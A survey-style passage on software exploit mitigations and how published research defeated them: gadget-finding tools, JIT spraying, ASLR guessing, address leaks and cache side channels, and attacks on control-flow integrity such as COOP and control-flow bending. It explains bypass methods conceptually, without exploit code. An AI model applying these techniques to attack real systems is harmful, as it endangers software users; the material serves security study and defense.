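Putting gadgets together by hand is slow. Early automated tools worked on large amounts of code, such as the C library or the Windows kernel. Once operating systems began to randomize the position of libraries, an attacker often had only the main program at a known address, and many programs are small. Schwartz and colleagues built a tool called Q to find out whether a small program still contained enough gadgets for an attack.

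Q works somewhat like a compiler limited to the instructions it can find. It classifies a gadget by its effect rather than its text, so multiplying a register by 1 and putting the result in another register counts as copying. To save time, it first runs each candidate on random inputs and discards those that give a wrong result. It then proves that the effect always holds for the rest. If a type of gadget is missing, Q looks for a combination of other gadgets that does the same job.

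Schwartz and colleagues ran Q on the 1,298 programs in the main program folder of one author's Linux computer, and set aside 66 that supported full randomization. The success rate depended on the size of the program:

| What the chain had to do | Size of program | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Write to a chosen address, or call a library function that the program already uses | 20 KB or more | 80% |
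| Call any function in the C library | 100 KB or more | 80% |

These figures measure whether a chain exists, but an attacker still needs a bug that gives control of the stack. Q's chains are not Turing-complete, because small programs often lacked the gadgets for conditional jumps and Schwartz and colleagues decided that practical attacks did not need them.

Schwartz and colleagues also used Q to repair old exploits that W^X and ASLR had stopped. Q records the instructions that the program executes while processing the old exploit, and derives a formula for all inputs that follow the same path. It then adds the conditions that the hijacked jump must go to the start of the chain and that the chain must be in memory at the right place, and gives the formula to a solver. Q produced working exploits for nine known vulnerabilities, five on Windows and four on Linux. For eight of the nine, it could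 also start another program. The recording and analysis took no more than about six and a half minutes for any of them. Schwartz and colleagues do not report how many exploits they tried, so the success rate is unknown. The method also needs some code at a known address, and they acknowledge that it cannot reliably attack a program whose code is all randomized.

### Why the hardware cannot forbid it

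The last step of the model in the *SoK* has no policy against code reuse, because the permission bit records only whether a page contains code, not which instruction should run next or whether an attacker chose the address. The program itself needs to run the add instruction in the example, so blocking it would break the program.

Unintended gadgets are a partial exception, since no correct program runs them. A rule that instructions must start at fixed boundaries would exclude them, though intended gadgets would remain. Researchers have designed such a scheme for x86, but Shacham points out that it makes code larger and possibly slower, and that programs built with it cannot use libraries built without it.

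A defense against code reuse therefore has to act at one of the model's earlier steps. Roemer and colleagues describe the underlying mistake as believing that keeping out malicious code is enough to prevent malicious computation.

### Code that has to be data first

Just-in-time compilers are the exception to read-only code because they write machine code to memory as data and then run it. Browsers use them to run a website's JavaScript. The simplest design keeps the memory page both writable and executable, which breaks W^X. A more careful design changes the permissions after writing the code, but an attacker who can write to memory before the change can still replace the code with their own.

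JIT spraying, which Dion Blazakis described in 2010, lets an attacker run code without writing to the code page. The attacker's script contains a long calculation with chosen numbers, which the compiler places inside the instructions it generates. The attacker then uses a separate memory error to jump into the middle of one of those instructions, where the processor executes the numbers as instructions. The script makes the compiler produce many copies (the "spraying"), so a rough guess at an address has a good chance of reaching one. This bypasses ASLR as well as non-executable memory.

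Perfect enforcement of W^X would not stop JIT spraying, because the compiler writes the page legitimately and the page becomes executable only afterwards. The attacker only influences what the compiler writes. Browser makers can turn the compiler off, which slows the browser, or make its output harder to predict, for example by disguising the script's numbers before storing them. JIT spraying is also harder on processors with fixed-length instructions, for the same reason that unintended gadgets are harder to find there.

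### What attackers lost

Plain code injection no longer works where a system fully enforces W^X. Mortimer lists this as the starting point for ROP: attackers "cannot just upload shellcode anymore". Wojtczuk acknowledged in 1998 that the stack patch stopped people who relied on ready-made scripts. Schwartz (2011) points out that non-executable memory also protects programs whose source code is unavailable, which matters for old software.

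It is harder to judge how much work non-executable memory added for a skilled attacker. The *SoK* lists six exploits for flaws from 2011 and 2012, in software that includes Internet Explorer, Firefox and Flash. All six used ROP to get past DEP and an information leak to get past ASLR. Szekeres and colleagues picked them as examples of successful attacks, so they can't be used to estimate how many attackers gave up. The six exploits did need extra work, much of which a tool such as Q could later reuse.

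Roemer and colleagues go further and argue that W^X makes no difference if ASLR is effective, because injected code and reused code both require an address. This is true only if ASLR hides addresses well. Without W^X, an attacker who does not know the exact address can fill much of the heap with copies of the injected code, each preceded by a long run of harmless instructions, so that a jump to roughly the right area runs the code. A jump to a gadget must land on exactly the right byte, and an attacker usually cannot make more copies of the gadget unless the program has a just-in-time compiler that can be made to produce them.

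## Why was randomizing addresses not enough?

An attacker can reuse a gadget or a library function only if they know its address. In the 1990s, addresses were easy to find because every copy of the same release loaded its libraries at the same ones. Address space layout randomization (ASLR) randomizes these addresses so that attackers can't know them in advance. PaX, the Linux patch that also implemented W^X, introduced ASLR in 2001. OpenBSD turned on its own version by default in 2003, Linux added a weaker form in 2005, and Windows followed with Vista.

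### What moves, and how far

When a program needs a new region of memory, Linux normally searches upward from a fixed starting address and uses the first gap that is large enough. The PaX design note describes adding a random number to that starting address. PaX picks three such numbers for each program: one for the program's own code and global data, one for the "mapped" area, which holds the libraries and most of the heap, and one for the main stack. Everything inside an area shifts by the same amount.

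On a 32-bit system, PaX randomizes 16 bits of the base addresses of the executable and mapped areas, and 24 bits of the stack's. The mapped area gets only 16 because the lowest 12 bits of an address give the position within a page, and the operating system can only move whole pages. PaX also does not randomize the top four bits, so that programs can still get large contiguous blocks of memory.

The numbers stay the same until the program ends, and any worker that it creates with fork inherits them.

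### The arithmetic of guessing

Sixteen random bits allow N = 2^16 = 65,536 positions. If the layout stays fixed while the attacker guesses, they can rule out each wrong position. The right one is equally likely to be at any place in the order of guesses, so the average number of tries is (1 + 2 + ... + N)/N = (N + 1)/2, or about 32,768.

If the program gets a new layout after every crash, the attacker can't narrow the search by ruling out positions. Each try succeeds with probability 1/N, so the average number of tries is N, or 65,536. After 32,768 tries, the attacker has a 50% chance of having succeeded against a fixed layout and a 39% chance against a changing one. Choosing a new layout after every guess only doubles the average number of tries, as one extra random bit would.

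Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, measured how long it takes to guess randomized addresses. They ran the Apache web server on 32-bit Linux with PaX and added a stack overflow modeled on a real flaw in an Oracle add-on. The usual return-to-libc attack needs both a stack address, with 24 random bits, and a library address, with 16. The researchers used a pointer that Apache had left on the stack, so they had to guess only the library address.

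The attack replaces the return address with a guess at the location of a library function that pauses the program. If the guess is wrong, the worker crashes and Apache forks a new one with the same layout. When a guess is right, the connection hangs for 16 seconds, which tells the attacker where the whole library is. The attacker then uses the overflow again to call the function that runs shell commands. Over ten trials, this took 216 seconds on average, ranging from 29 to 810. Apache's default maximum of 150 simultaneous workers limited the speed, so a server with fewer workers would have taken longer to compromise.

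PaX's developers had suggested combining ASLR with a monitor that reacts to crashes. Shacham and colleagues doubted this would work. An administrator can't diagnose the problem in the 216 seconds the attack took, and a monitor that shuts the server down lets anyone who can crash it take it offline. If the monitor reacts only after ten crashes in a minute, the attacker can make nine attempts a minute without triggering it.

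At nine attempts a minute, the average attack would take about two and a half days instead of 216 seconds, which would give a defender a fair chance to notice. With 28 random bits instead of 16, it would take about 28 years at the same rate.

### More bits on 64-bit systems

Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit machines to have at least 40 bits available for randomization, and considered guessing that many bits no threat because somebody would notice the attack. The table scales up the guessing speed they measured, assuming that the layout stays fixed and that the attacker can crash the server without limit.

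| Random bits | Average number of tries | Time at the 2004 speed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32,768 | 216 seconds |
| 20 | 524,288 | 58 minutes |
| 24 | 8.4 million | 15 hours |
| 28 | 134 million | 10 days |
| 40 | 550 billion | 115 years |

Operating systems randomized fewer address bits than they could have. In *ASLR on the Line*, Gras, Razavi and colleagues (2017) report 28 random bits for programs on 64-bit Linux and only 17 to 19 for executables on Windows 10.

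Implementation mistakes can also remove bits of randomness without anyone noticing. *Exploiting Linux And PaX ASLR's Weaknesses On 32 And 64 Bit Systems* (2016) lists several. An integer overflow in Linux cut the number of possible stack positions by a factor of four, and on one family of AMD processors Linux lost three bits, or 87.5% of the possible positions. Linux 5.18 (2022) began aligning large files to 2-megabyte boundaries for speed, and the C library, which had grown large enough to be affected, lost 9 of its 28 bits.

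Even 28 bits of randomness help little if an attacker can guess an address one byte at a time. This is possible on a server that forks its workers if the attacker controls exactly where an overflow stops. Bittau and colleagues guessed the canary the same way.

### Code that stayed in place

ASLR also fails if anything useful to an attacker stays at a fixed address. A program's own code can move only if the compiler has built it to run at any address. Szekeres and colleagues found in their *SoK* that most Linux distributions in 2013 still randomized only the libraries and left the main program at a fixed address, because position-independent code slowed programs by about 10% on average. The tool Q exploited programs whose main code stayed at a fixed address.

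Heap spraying fills the heap with copies of injected code, or of any other data that an attacker has to locate. It works best on 32-bit systems, where there is less memory to fill.

A partial overwrite requires even less knowledge. x86 processors store the lowest byte of an address first, so an overflow that stops after one byte changes only the lowest byte of a pointer. The pointer then points to a nearby address, and the attacker never has to learn or guess the random part. A two-byte overflow replaces 16 bits, but 12 of them are the fixed position within a page and only four are random, so one attempt in 16 succeeds.

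### One address gives away the rest

Randomization moves everything in a library together, so the distances between its functions stay the same. Suppose a function for formatting text begins 20,000 bytes into a library, and a function for starting other programs begins 90,000 bytes into it. An attacker can read both numbers from their own copy of the library. If the vulnerable program reveals that the formatting function is at address 409,620,000, the library must start at 409,600,000, and the other function must be at 409,690,000. The same calculation works whether the address has 16 random bits or 40.

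A program's memory is full of addresses that would help an attacker if leaked. Return addresses point into code, and every C++ object with virtual functions contains a pointer to a table in the module that defines its class. Shacham and colleagues thought in 2004 that leaks could be hard to use against a server, because the attacker has to get the program to send the leaked value back over the network.

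In a browser, the attacker does not need to send anything back. A web page can include a script, which runs on the victim's machine inside the vulnerable program. The script can trigger the bug, receive the leaked value, do the subtraction and write the finished gadget chain into memory before the user has closed the page. Document readers and office programs run scripts too. Szekeres and colleagues list how each of their six published exploits against DEP and ASLR obtained an address:

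| Vulnerable software | Bug | How the exploit read the address | Script language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe Flash | Type confusion (treating one kind of object as another) | As a decimal number | ActionScript |
| Windows multimedia library, through Internet Explorer | Heap overflow | As part of a string whose length it had changed | JavaScript |
| ProFTPD, a file server | Use after free | In place of the server's "transfer complete" message | None |
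| Firefox | Use after free | As part of a string whose length it had changed | JavaScript |
| Windows XML library, through Internet Explorer | Uninitialized pointer | As a color value | JavaScript |
| Internet Explorer 9 and 10 | Heap overflow | As part of a string whose length it had changed | JavaScript |

The method that appears three times works because a browser stores a string's length next to its characters. When a script asks for character 5,000 of a ten-character string, the browser compares 5,000 with the stored length and refuses the request. If a memory error has replaced the stored length with a huge number, this bounds check passes, and the script receives whatever is in memory at that distance from the string.

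ProFTPD is the only one of the six that runs no scripts. Its exploit redirected a pointer that normally points to a status message, so the server sent the leaked data. Szekeres and colleagues write that getting such data out of a server was once very challenging.

### Shuffling the code itself

Address randomization moves each module as one block, so a single leaked address is enough to locate everything in it. Several research groups therefore proposed fine-grained randomization, which also changes the layout inside the module. Some schemes shuffle functions, and others shuffle basic blocks (runs of instructions without a jump in the middle), swap registers, replace instructions with equivalent ones or move each instruction separately. An attacker who learns one address still doesn't know where anything else is.

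In 2004, Shacham and colleagues considered randomly reordering the functions in a library but found two drawbacks. Reordering doesn't help against an attack that needs only one function, because that function's address is no harder to guess. It also uses more memory, because programs can share a library's pages in physical memory only if those pages are identical for all of them. Shuffling page-sized groups of functions preserves the sharing but leaves fewer pieces to reorder.

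How well fine-grained randomization works against leaks depends on how many leaks the attacker gets. Its designers mostly assumed one. Snow, Monrose and colleagues (2013), in *Just-In-Time Code Reuse*, observed that a script can usually trigger the same leak again and again, and built an attack that reads the shuffled code while the program runs:

1. The attacker's script obtains one pointer to code. The whole 4,096-byte page around that address must exist, so the script can read all of it without a crash.
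2. It decodes the instructions on that page and collects the destinations of calls and jumps. Many are on other pages, which must exist as well.
3. It reads those pages in turn, and continues until it has found enough gadgets and the functions that Windows programs use to look up other functions by name.
4. A small compiler, also part of the script, translates the attacker's program into a chain of these gadgets.

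No step uses prior knowledge of the layout. An exploit writer has to supply only the repeatable leak and the first pointer.

The attack took 22.5 seconds against Internet Explorer 8 on Windows 7, using a real vulnerability, and found everything it needed in 50 pages. It took 2.3 seconds against Internet Explorer 10, using a leak that the researchers had added. They also started the search from each of 7,398 code pages in a stored copy of Internet Explorer's memory, and could build a chain from 78% of them. In 67% of cases they also found a gadget that moves the stack pointer to the attacker's data, which many heap exploits need.

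None of these tests used a browser with fine-grained randomization switched on. Snow and colleagues tried one published randomizer, reported to break about 80% of useful gadgets, but the programs it produced crashed. They then ran it on 52 Windows libraries, and the randomized versions had slightly more gadgets than the originals, because changing code can create new gadgets as well as remove old ones. The prototype's one real dependence on the code's form is that it recognizes the lookup functions by the instructions around calls to them. A scheme that rewrote those instructions would defeat the prototype as built, though Snow and colleagues expected looser pattern matching to solve this.

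Randomizing again while the program runs, if done quickly enough, would make the addresses an attacker has collected useless. One scheme for operating system kernels slowed the system by over 10% when it ran every five seconds and by nearly 50% when it ran every second. The fastest browser attack took 2.3 seconds, so a defender would need an interval close to one second. Szekeres and colleagues found that defenses with more than about 10% overhead are rarely widely adopted. Snow and colleagues saw more promise in control-flow integrity, which has no layout to keep secret.

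### Leaks without a bug

All the leaks described so far come from a flaw in the program, which a developer could fix. A side channel reveals information through a side effect of normal operation, such as how long a step takes, so even a program without errors can leak.

The attack by Gras and colleagues uses a side effect of caches, which are small, fast memories in the processor that hold recently used data. Reading a cached value is much faster than fetching it from main memory, so anyone who can time a read can tell whether the value was cached.

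Program addresses are virtual, which means that the processor has to translate each one into a location in physical memory. On 64-bit x86 processors of the time, it divided the 48 bits of an address into five parts:

```
|  table 4  |  table 3  |  table 2  |  table 1  |  place in page  |
|  9 bits   |  9 bits   |  9 bits   |  9 bits   |     12 bits     |
```

Each of the first four parts of a virtual address selects one of 512 entries in a table. The first three entries each point to the next table, and the fourth gives the physical page. The positions of these entries are therefore part of the virtual address, which ASLR must keep secret. The processor reads the tables through the same caches as ordinary data, including the attacker's.

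The attacker empties part of the cache by reading a lot of other memory, makes the processor translate the target address, and times the translation. If it is slow, an entry it needed was in the part the attacker emptied. Repeating this for every part shows which group of entries the processor used. The cache stores table entries in groups of eight, so this step gives six of the nine address bits that select an entry in each table.

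The attacker finds the remaining three bits by accessing nearby addresses. Suppose the entry in table 1 is number 300, which belongs to the group from 296 to 303. The attacker knows the group but not the place within it, so they access the next page, which uses entry 301, and then the pages after it. The fourth step reaches entry 304, and the slow part of the cache changes. The original entry was therefore four places before the start of the next group. The attacker does the same for the other tables, with larger steps.

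The attack solves each table separately, so four tables of 512 entries give only 2,048 candidates. Guessing the whole address at once would mean choosing among 512^4, or about 69 billion. Extra random bits therefore add very little work, and VUSec, the Amsterdam research group behind the attack, notes on its project page that even a perfect ASLR with 36 bits would not be safe.

Gras and colleagues wrote the attack in JavaScript, so visiting a web page is enough to run it. Browsers had already made their clocks less precise to prevent timing attacks, so the researchers built more precise ones from other browser features. They defeated 28 bits of randomization in 150 seconds on Linux, finding heap addresses in Chrome and Firefox and the address of just-in-time compiled code in Firefox. The method also worked on every other modern processor design they tried, including ones from AMD and ARM.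 It causes no crashes, so a crash monitor would not detect it.

The side channel only finds addresses, so an attacker still needs a memory error to take over the browser, but no longer needs a second one to leak addresses. Gras and colleagues concluded that ASLR is "fundamentally flawed" wherever untrusted code runs in a sandbox, and that new defenses should not rely on secret addresses. Their fixes could limit the attack but not eliminate it, because doing without the cache would slow everything down. On a server that never runs an attacker's code, the attacker cannot take the timing measurements, so ASLR still makes them find a leak or risk crashes.

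### The kernel's 512 positions

The operating system's kernel can also start at a random address, which is known as kernel ASLR. On 64-bit machines, Linux places the kernel within a one-gigabyte range in steps of two megabytes, which gives 512 possible positions, or 9 bits of randomness. Nine bits protect a kernel better than a web server, because a wrong guess can crash the whole machine and the kernel picks a new position when it restarts. Guessing the position would take about 500 reboots on average.

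Side channels can reveal kernel addresses without causing reboots. An ordinary program can't read kernel memory, but it can try an operation on a kernel address and time how long the processor takes to reject or ignore it. In late 2017, Linux developers responded to these attacks with kernel page-table isolation, which removes most of the kernel from the tables the processor uses while an ordinary program runs. Some side channels remain, such as those through the branch predictor, which guesses where upcoming jumps will go.

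Newer processors have also added instructions that attackers can time. *Demoting Security via Exploitation of Cache Demote Operation* (2025) describes an attack using a recent Intel instruction that moves data from a processor core's own cache to a more distant one. The instruction finishes faster if the kernel is at the given address than if nothing is there. A program without special privileges times it at all 512 possible kernel positions and picks the fast one. On Ubuntu 24.04 this took 2.49 milliseconds on average and found the right position 99.8% of the time. The attack works only on processors that have this instruction, but it doesn't require a flaw in Linux.

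A kernel attacker typically already runs a program on the machine, so they are well placed to use such a channel. They may not need one if the kernel bug itself lets them leak an address, as in the exploit that Hu and colleagues traced.

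## What does control-flow integrity enforce, and what does it allow?

Control-flow integrity (CFI) lets a program make only the jumps, calls and returns that its code provides for. Snow and colleagues preferred it to more randomization. Earlier systems had restricted jumps in similar ways, but *Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) gave the first formal description, along with a working Windows implementation.

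The original design of control-flow integrity assumes an attacker who can change any data in the program's memory at any time, including every function pointer and return address. The attacker cannot change the code itself or the few processor registers that the checks use.

### The graph and the check

A control-flow graph represents a program as a graph whose nodes are stretches of code and whose edges are the permitted transfers between them. A tool computes it from either the source code or the compiled file before the program runs.

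Most transfers need no check because their destination is part of the instruction, which is in read-only memory. The exceptions are indirect transfers. Researchers call indirect calls and jumps forward edges, because they take the program somewhere new, and returns backward edges, because they go back to the caller.

Abadi and colleagues give the example of a sorting function. A program uses it twice, once to sort a list in ascending order and once to sort another in descending order. Each time, it passes the sorting function a pointer to a comparison function, "less than" or "greater than". The sorting function calls whichever one it was given, so this call has two legitimate targets. The CFI tool puts the same number, called a label, at the start of both functions and adds a check before the call:

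```
in the sorting function, before the call:
      stop the program unless label 17 is at the target
      call the target

less_than:       label 17, then the function's own code
greater_than:    label 17, then the function's own code
```

If an attacker changes the pointer to an address in the middle of another function, the check finds no label 17 there and ends the program.

The scheme depends on three assumptions. The number 17 (in practice a 32-bit value) must not occur anywhere else in the code. The program must not be able to modify its code, or an attacker could delete the check. It must also not be able to run data as code, or an attacker could write label 17 in front of injected instructions. CFI therefore relies on W^X. The check must also keep the target address in a register between the comparison and the jump, or an attacker could change the address after the comparison.

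Abadi and colleagues proved, for a simplified processor model, that a program with these checks never leaves its control-flow graph, whatever an attacker writes to data memory. The proof does not cover whether the graph contains a path useful to the attacker.

Abadi and colleagues, who introduced CFI in 2005, got encouraging results, but they tested it only against exploits that were not written to bypass it. Early tests of stack canaries had the same weakness. They examined well-known attacks by hand, including the Blaster and Slammer worms, and judged that CFI would have stopped all of them except Nimda and a few similar ones, which make a program misread its input and start a dangerous program by a route that the code allows. CFI also stopped all 18 attacks in a test suite for buffer overflows. It increased the running time of a set of standard benchmarks by 16% on average and by 45% in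 the worst case.

### Two real targets, 200 permitted ones

The check in the sorting function accepts both "less than" and "greater than", because both have label 17. The functions that a check accepts form an equivalence class. In the example this is harmless, since the program calls both.

When a tool cannot work out which functions a particular pointer may hold, it may have to permit every function whose address the program stores in a pointer. If there are 200 of these, the check at the call in the sorting function allows all 200, although that call only ever uses two. If one of the other 198 starts new programs or changes memory permissions, an attacker who controls the pointer can call it and pass the check.

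More information about the functions makes the class smaller. With invented numbers for the same program:

| Functions that the check permits | Size of the class |
|---|---|
| Any function whose address the program stores | 200 |
| Those that take two arguments | 60 |
| Those that take two whole numbers and return true or false | 8 |
| Those that the program really calls here | 2 |

The 2005 prototype used the broadest of these rules for calls. Abadi and colleagues thought even a coarse rule would give significant protection, because it prevents jumps into the middle of functions. They had built attacks on a small vulnerable function that got past both canaries and non-executable memory. Each attack began with a jump to four bytes in the middle of an existing function, which a coarse check blocks.

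Tools rarely enforce the most precise policy. A 2016 survey by Burow, Carr and colleagues, titled *Control-Flow Integrity* like the 2005 paper, points out that every known method of analyzing a program without running it permits some transfers that never happen. An unnecessary edge in the graph may help an attacker, but a missing edge crashes the program for an ordinary user, so developers build the tools to err on the permissive side.

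Labels can lose further precision even when the analysis is good. Suppose one call may reach only function A, while another may reach A or B. If A has a single label, B must share it for the second call to work, which lets the first call reach B too. A tool can avoid this by giving functions several labels or by duplicating A, but the program then becomes somewhat slower or larger.

### Returns and the shadow stack

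Returns are harder to restrict with a fixed graph. If a program calls a function from 50 places, the graph must always allow the function to return to any of them, even though only the place that made the most recent call is correct.

A shadow stack solves this by saving a second copy of each return address in a separate region that ordinary writes cannot reach. The function then returns to the protected address, or the program stops if the two copies differ. Abadi and colleagues built one with x86 segments, which Solar Designer had also used for his non-executable stack. CFI with this shadow stack slowed the benchmarks by 21% on average, compared with 16% for labels alone.

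Some later designs left the shadow stack out to save time and checked returns against labels, or did not check them at all.

### Why the first practical versions were coarse

Eight years after the first paper on CFI, hardly anyone used it. *Practical Control Flow Integrity and Randomization for Binary Executables* attributes this to three problems. CFI slowed programs down, many CFI tools needed debugging information that vendors of commercial software do not ship, and protected modules could not work with unprotected ones, so a company had to convert everything at once.

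CCFIR and bin-CFI worked directly on compiled programs. A compiled file no longer records the types of its functions, so these tools had to use very broad classes of allowed targets. Under a typical policy, which has two or three classes, an indirect call may go to the start of any function, and a return may go to any instruction that follows a call. In exchange, the programs ran almost as fast as before. Burow and colleagues list an average overhead of 2.1% for CCFIR and 8.5% for bin-CFI.

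Two other systems, kBouncer and ROPecker, checked control flow only at critical moments, such as just before a system call, rather than at every transfer. They looked for patterns typical of ROP in the record that Intel processors keep of the 16 most recent indirect branches.

Researchers usually scored such defenses by average indirect target reduction (AIR), the average share of the program's code that an indirect transfer can no longer reach. Almost every design scored above 99%. Burow and colleagues show that such scores mean little, using the standard C library of one Linux release as an example. It contains 1.8 million bytes of code, so an AIR of 99.9% still leaves 1,841 possible targets, and an attacker may need only a handful.

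### What broke the coarse versions

In 2014, several groups attacked these policies. *Out of Control*, by Göktaş and colleagues, showed that code reuse was still possible under the loose rules of systems such as CCFIR and bin-CFI. The attack used two kinds of gadgets that the rules permit, those that begin just after a call and those that begin at the start of a function. These gadgets are longer than ordinary ROP gadgets and have more side effects, which makes them harder to chain, but the researchers built a working exploit for Internet Explorer.

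Davi, Lehmann and colleagues (2014), in *Stitching the Gadgets*, covered more systems, including kBouncer, ROPecker, bin-CFI and EMET, a Microsoft tool that added protections to existing Windows programs. They combined the strictest rules from all of them into one policy, so the result does not depend on a gap in any single product. The policy still allowed a Turing-complete set of gadgets, and they rewrote existing exploits to comply with it.

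In 2015, Carlini, Barresi and colleagues, in *Control-Flow Bending*, reduced the question to a very small program. It has a few dozen lines of code, one stack overflow and one leak, and it uses the standard C library. They protected it with a policy somewhat stricter than the published coarse ones:

| | Without CFI | With coarse CFI |
|---|---|---|
| Possible targets | 1,850,580 | 19,611 |
| Gadgets | 128,929 | 1,462 |
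| AIR | 0% | 99.06% |

Five of the remaining gadgets, all from the C library, were enough to read and write any memory and call any function, which let the attacker run any code. Larger programs contain more permitted targets, so Carlini and colleagues argue that a policy that fails on this program will also fail on real software. They recommend this test for new designs but caution that passing it does not prove a design secure.

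A coarse rule still helped, as predicted in 2005, but only against exploits that jump into the middle of functions. It did not help against attackers who knew the rule and looked for useful code at the permitted places.

### Attacks on more precise graphs

These attacks depended on classes far larger than necessary. Two attacks published in 2015 showed that stopping such attacks with a finer graph is difficult in practice.

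Counterfeit object-oriented programming (COOP), by Schuster and colleagues, targets C++ programs. A virtual call looks up its target in the function table that the object points to. A COOP attacker creates fake objects in memory that point to the program's real tables. The attack also needs a loop in the program that calls a virtual function on each object in a list, as a drawing program might do for every shape on a page. When the loop runs over the fake objects, it calls genuine functions in a sequence the attacker has chosen.

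Every call in a COOP attack starts at a real virtual call site and reaches the start of a real virtual function, and every return goes back to its caller. A coarse policy therefore permits the attack, and a shadow stack detects no mismatch. Schuster and colleagues proved that COOP is Turing-complete under realistic conditions and demonstrated it on Internet Explorer and Firefox. Burow and colleagues conclude that a check on virtual calls must consider the types in the source code. If the drawing program's loop may only call functions that belong to shapes, the attacker loses most of the functions they could otherwise call.

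*Control Jujutsu*, by Evans and colleagues, assumed a much better defense, with as many labels as the graph requires, a strong source-code analysis tool, and a shadow stack. This defense still failed to protect the web servers Apache and nginx. Because these servers support plugins, their central code calls plugin functions through general-purpose pointers. The analysis could not distinguish the different uses of these pointers, so it merged their sets of targets, and the merged sets were large enough to include dangerous targets. Writing code this way is ordinary good programming style, and developers would have to write less flexible software to avoid the problem.

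Some attacks defeat the checks without relying on the transfers that the control-flow graph allows. In *Losing Control*, Conti, Crane and colleagues exploited the way compilers manage registers. The check is safe only while the target address stays in a register, but a compiler that runs short of registers may store the address on the stack, where an attacker can change it after the check. Compiler developers can fix this kind of flaw without changing the policy.

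### An ideal graph

Carlini and colleagues also asked what CFI could achieve if every engineering problem were solved. They defined an ideal policy that permits a transfer only if some legitimate run of the program makes it, so removing any edge from the policy's control-flow graph would break the program. Nobody knows how to build such a graph, so instead of implementing the policy, they checked by hand that every indirect transfer in each attack also occurs in normal use.

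Unlike a data-only attack, control-flow bending lets the attacker change function pointers and return addresses, but only to values that an ideal control-flow integrity policy permits.

Without a shadow stack, most of the attacker's freedom comes from returns. Suppose functions A and C both call function B. The control-flow graph has to let B return to either of them, so an attacker can enter B from A and leave it into C. Functions that copy data are especially useful to the attacker. A program calls them from hundreds of places, and an attacker who controls their arguments can make them overwrite their own return address and return to any of those places.

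The study covered six programs with known vulnerabilities. For the last two columns, it assumed an attacker who can write to any memory once and whose goal is to run any code or commands with the program's full permissions.

| Program | Did the real bug give control of memory under ideal CFI? | Goal reached without a shadow stack | Goal reached with a shadow stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| nginx | Yes | Yes | No |
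| Apache | No | Yes | Yes |
| smbclient | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wireshark | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Xpdf | Not tested | Yes | No |
| MySQL client | Not tested | Yes | No |

"No" in the last column means they found no way, which is weaker than a proof. For nginx, they give a reason to think none exists. Only the main process starts other programs, and the graph has no path to that code from the workers, which handle requests. CFI with a shadow stack thus separated the privileges of the main process and the workers without extra work by nginx's developers.

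In the three programs that remained exploitable, an attacker can misuse powerful functions that the developers built for legitimate users. Smbclient, a file-sharing client, contains an interpreter for file-server commands, and an attacker who controls memory can feed it commands. Wireshark, which records network traffic, can save files, so the attacker can overwrite any file that the user has permission to write to. Apache can run shell commands through one of its modules, and the attacker only has to make it use that module.

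Assuming that an attacker gets one arbitrary write to memory is generous to the attacker, but three of the four bugs that could be examined did allow at least that. The fourth, in Apache, is the kind of bug CFI helps most against. On some systems it let an attacker replace a function pointer, but CFI made the replacement useless and stopped the attack before it gained control of anything.

Carlini and colleagues conclude that CFI without protection for returns is broken, and that CFI with a shadow stack is useful but incomplete. The combination forces attackers to tailor each exploit to one application and limits them to system calls that the application itself makes. A more precise control-flow graph cannot stop the remaining attacks, because they use only edges that the program needs.

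### What vendors shipped

By the time of these attacks, CFI was already entering commercial products, with much less precision than the ideal policy.

Microsoft's Control Flow Guard (CFG) checks indirect calls in Windows programs, but not returns. The compiler lists the valid function entry points, and any indirect call may go to any of them, so the policy is close to the broadest one in the table for the sorting function. Burow and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 2.3% from CFG.

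Clang, LLVM's C and C++ compiler, has a more precise version. It permits an indirect call only to functions with the same argument and return types as the pointer, and a virtual call only to functions from the right family of classes. This rules out most of the fake objects that COOP relies on. Burow and colleagues found that the LLVM 3.9 version slowed programs by 4.4% on average. Clang's CFI also doesn't check returns, and it usually requires the compiler to process the whole program at once, which is inconvenient for very large projects.

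Both figures are below 5%, the limit on overhead that companies want for a mitigation, according to the *SoK* by Szekeres and colleagues. But they are averages over benchmarks, and programs that make many indirect or virtual calls slow down noticeably more.

To compare precision, Burow and colleagues divide the number of equivalence classes in a program by the size of the largest class. A higher score means greater precision. If a program has 200 permitted functions in a single class, the score is 1/200, or 0.005. If the same functions are split into 20 classes and the largest has 50, the score is 20/50, or 0.4. The measure is crude, since it does not distinguish a class of harmless functions from one that contains a function for changing memory permissions. The researchers would have preferred to have experts attack each system, but that would have taken a great deal of manual work for each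 program.

Their results suggest that average class size can be misleading. A more precise analysis usually made the typical class smaller but often left a few very large ones. In a benchmark based on the Perl interpreter, the largest classes under one tool's more precise settings were as big as the typical class under its crudest setting. An attacker can choose which call to corrupt and would look for one with a large class. Some large classes are unavoidable. When the researchers recorded the targets that each program used, they found that several programs had calls with many genuine targets.

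For returns, they recommend a shadow stack in all cases. Software versions cost between 3% and 14% according to a study that they cite, so hardware support was attractive. Intel announced Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET) in 2016, and processors with it arrived in 2020. It has two parts:

- A shadow stack, which the processor maintains itself. Page permissions protect its memory, and only special instructions can write to it.
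- Indirect branch tracking, which requires every indirect call or jump to land on a special marker instruction.

The shadow stack is as precise as a check on returns can be. The branch tracking puts every marker in the program in a single class, which makes it about as coarse as the policies researchers broke in 2014. Software checks such as Clang's can work alongside it and make up for this.

### Signed pointers and the PACMAN attack

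Arm took a different approach, called pointer authentication, which puts a short cryptographic code in the bits of a 64-bit pointer that the address doesn't need. When a program stores a pointer, the processor computes the code from the address, a secret key and a context value, such as the current stack position. It computes the code again before the program uses the pointer. If the codes differ, the pointer becomes invalid and the program normally crashes. Apple has used pointer authentication in iPhones since 2018 and later added it to Macs.

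This check doesn't require a tool to compute a control-flow graph. C-CFI, an earlier software system, applied the same idea by storing a longer code next to each pointer. Burow and colleagues list an average overhead of 45% for C-CFI, while the hardware check takes a few processor cycles.

Under pointer authentication, pointers signed with the same key and context form the counterpart of an equivalence class, because an attacker can copy one over another and the check still succeeds. Precision therefore depends on how much the contexts vary. Including the stack pointer in the context makes a signed return address hard to reuse elsewhere, but function pointers signed with the same key and a context of zero are all interchangeable.

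The other weakness is that the code is a short secret. On Apple's M1 processor it has 16 bits in the usual configuration, which gives 65,536 possible values. This should be enough as long as each wrong guess causes a crash, particularly in the kernel.

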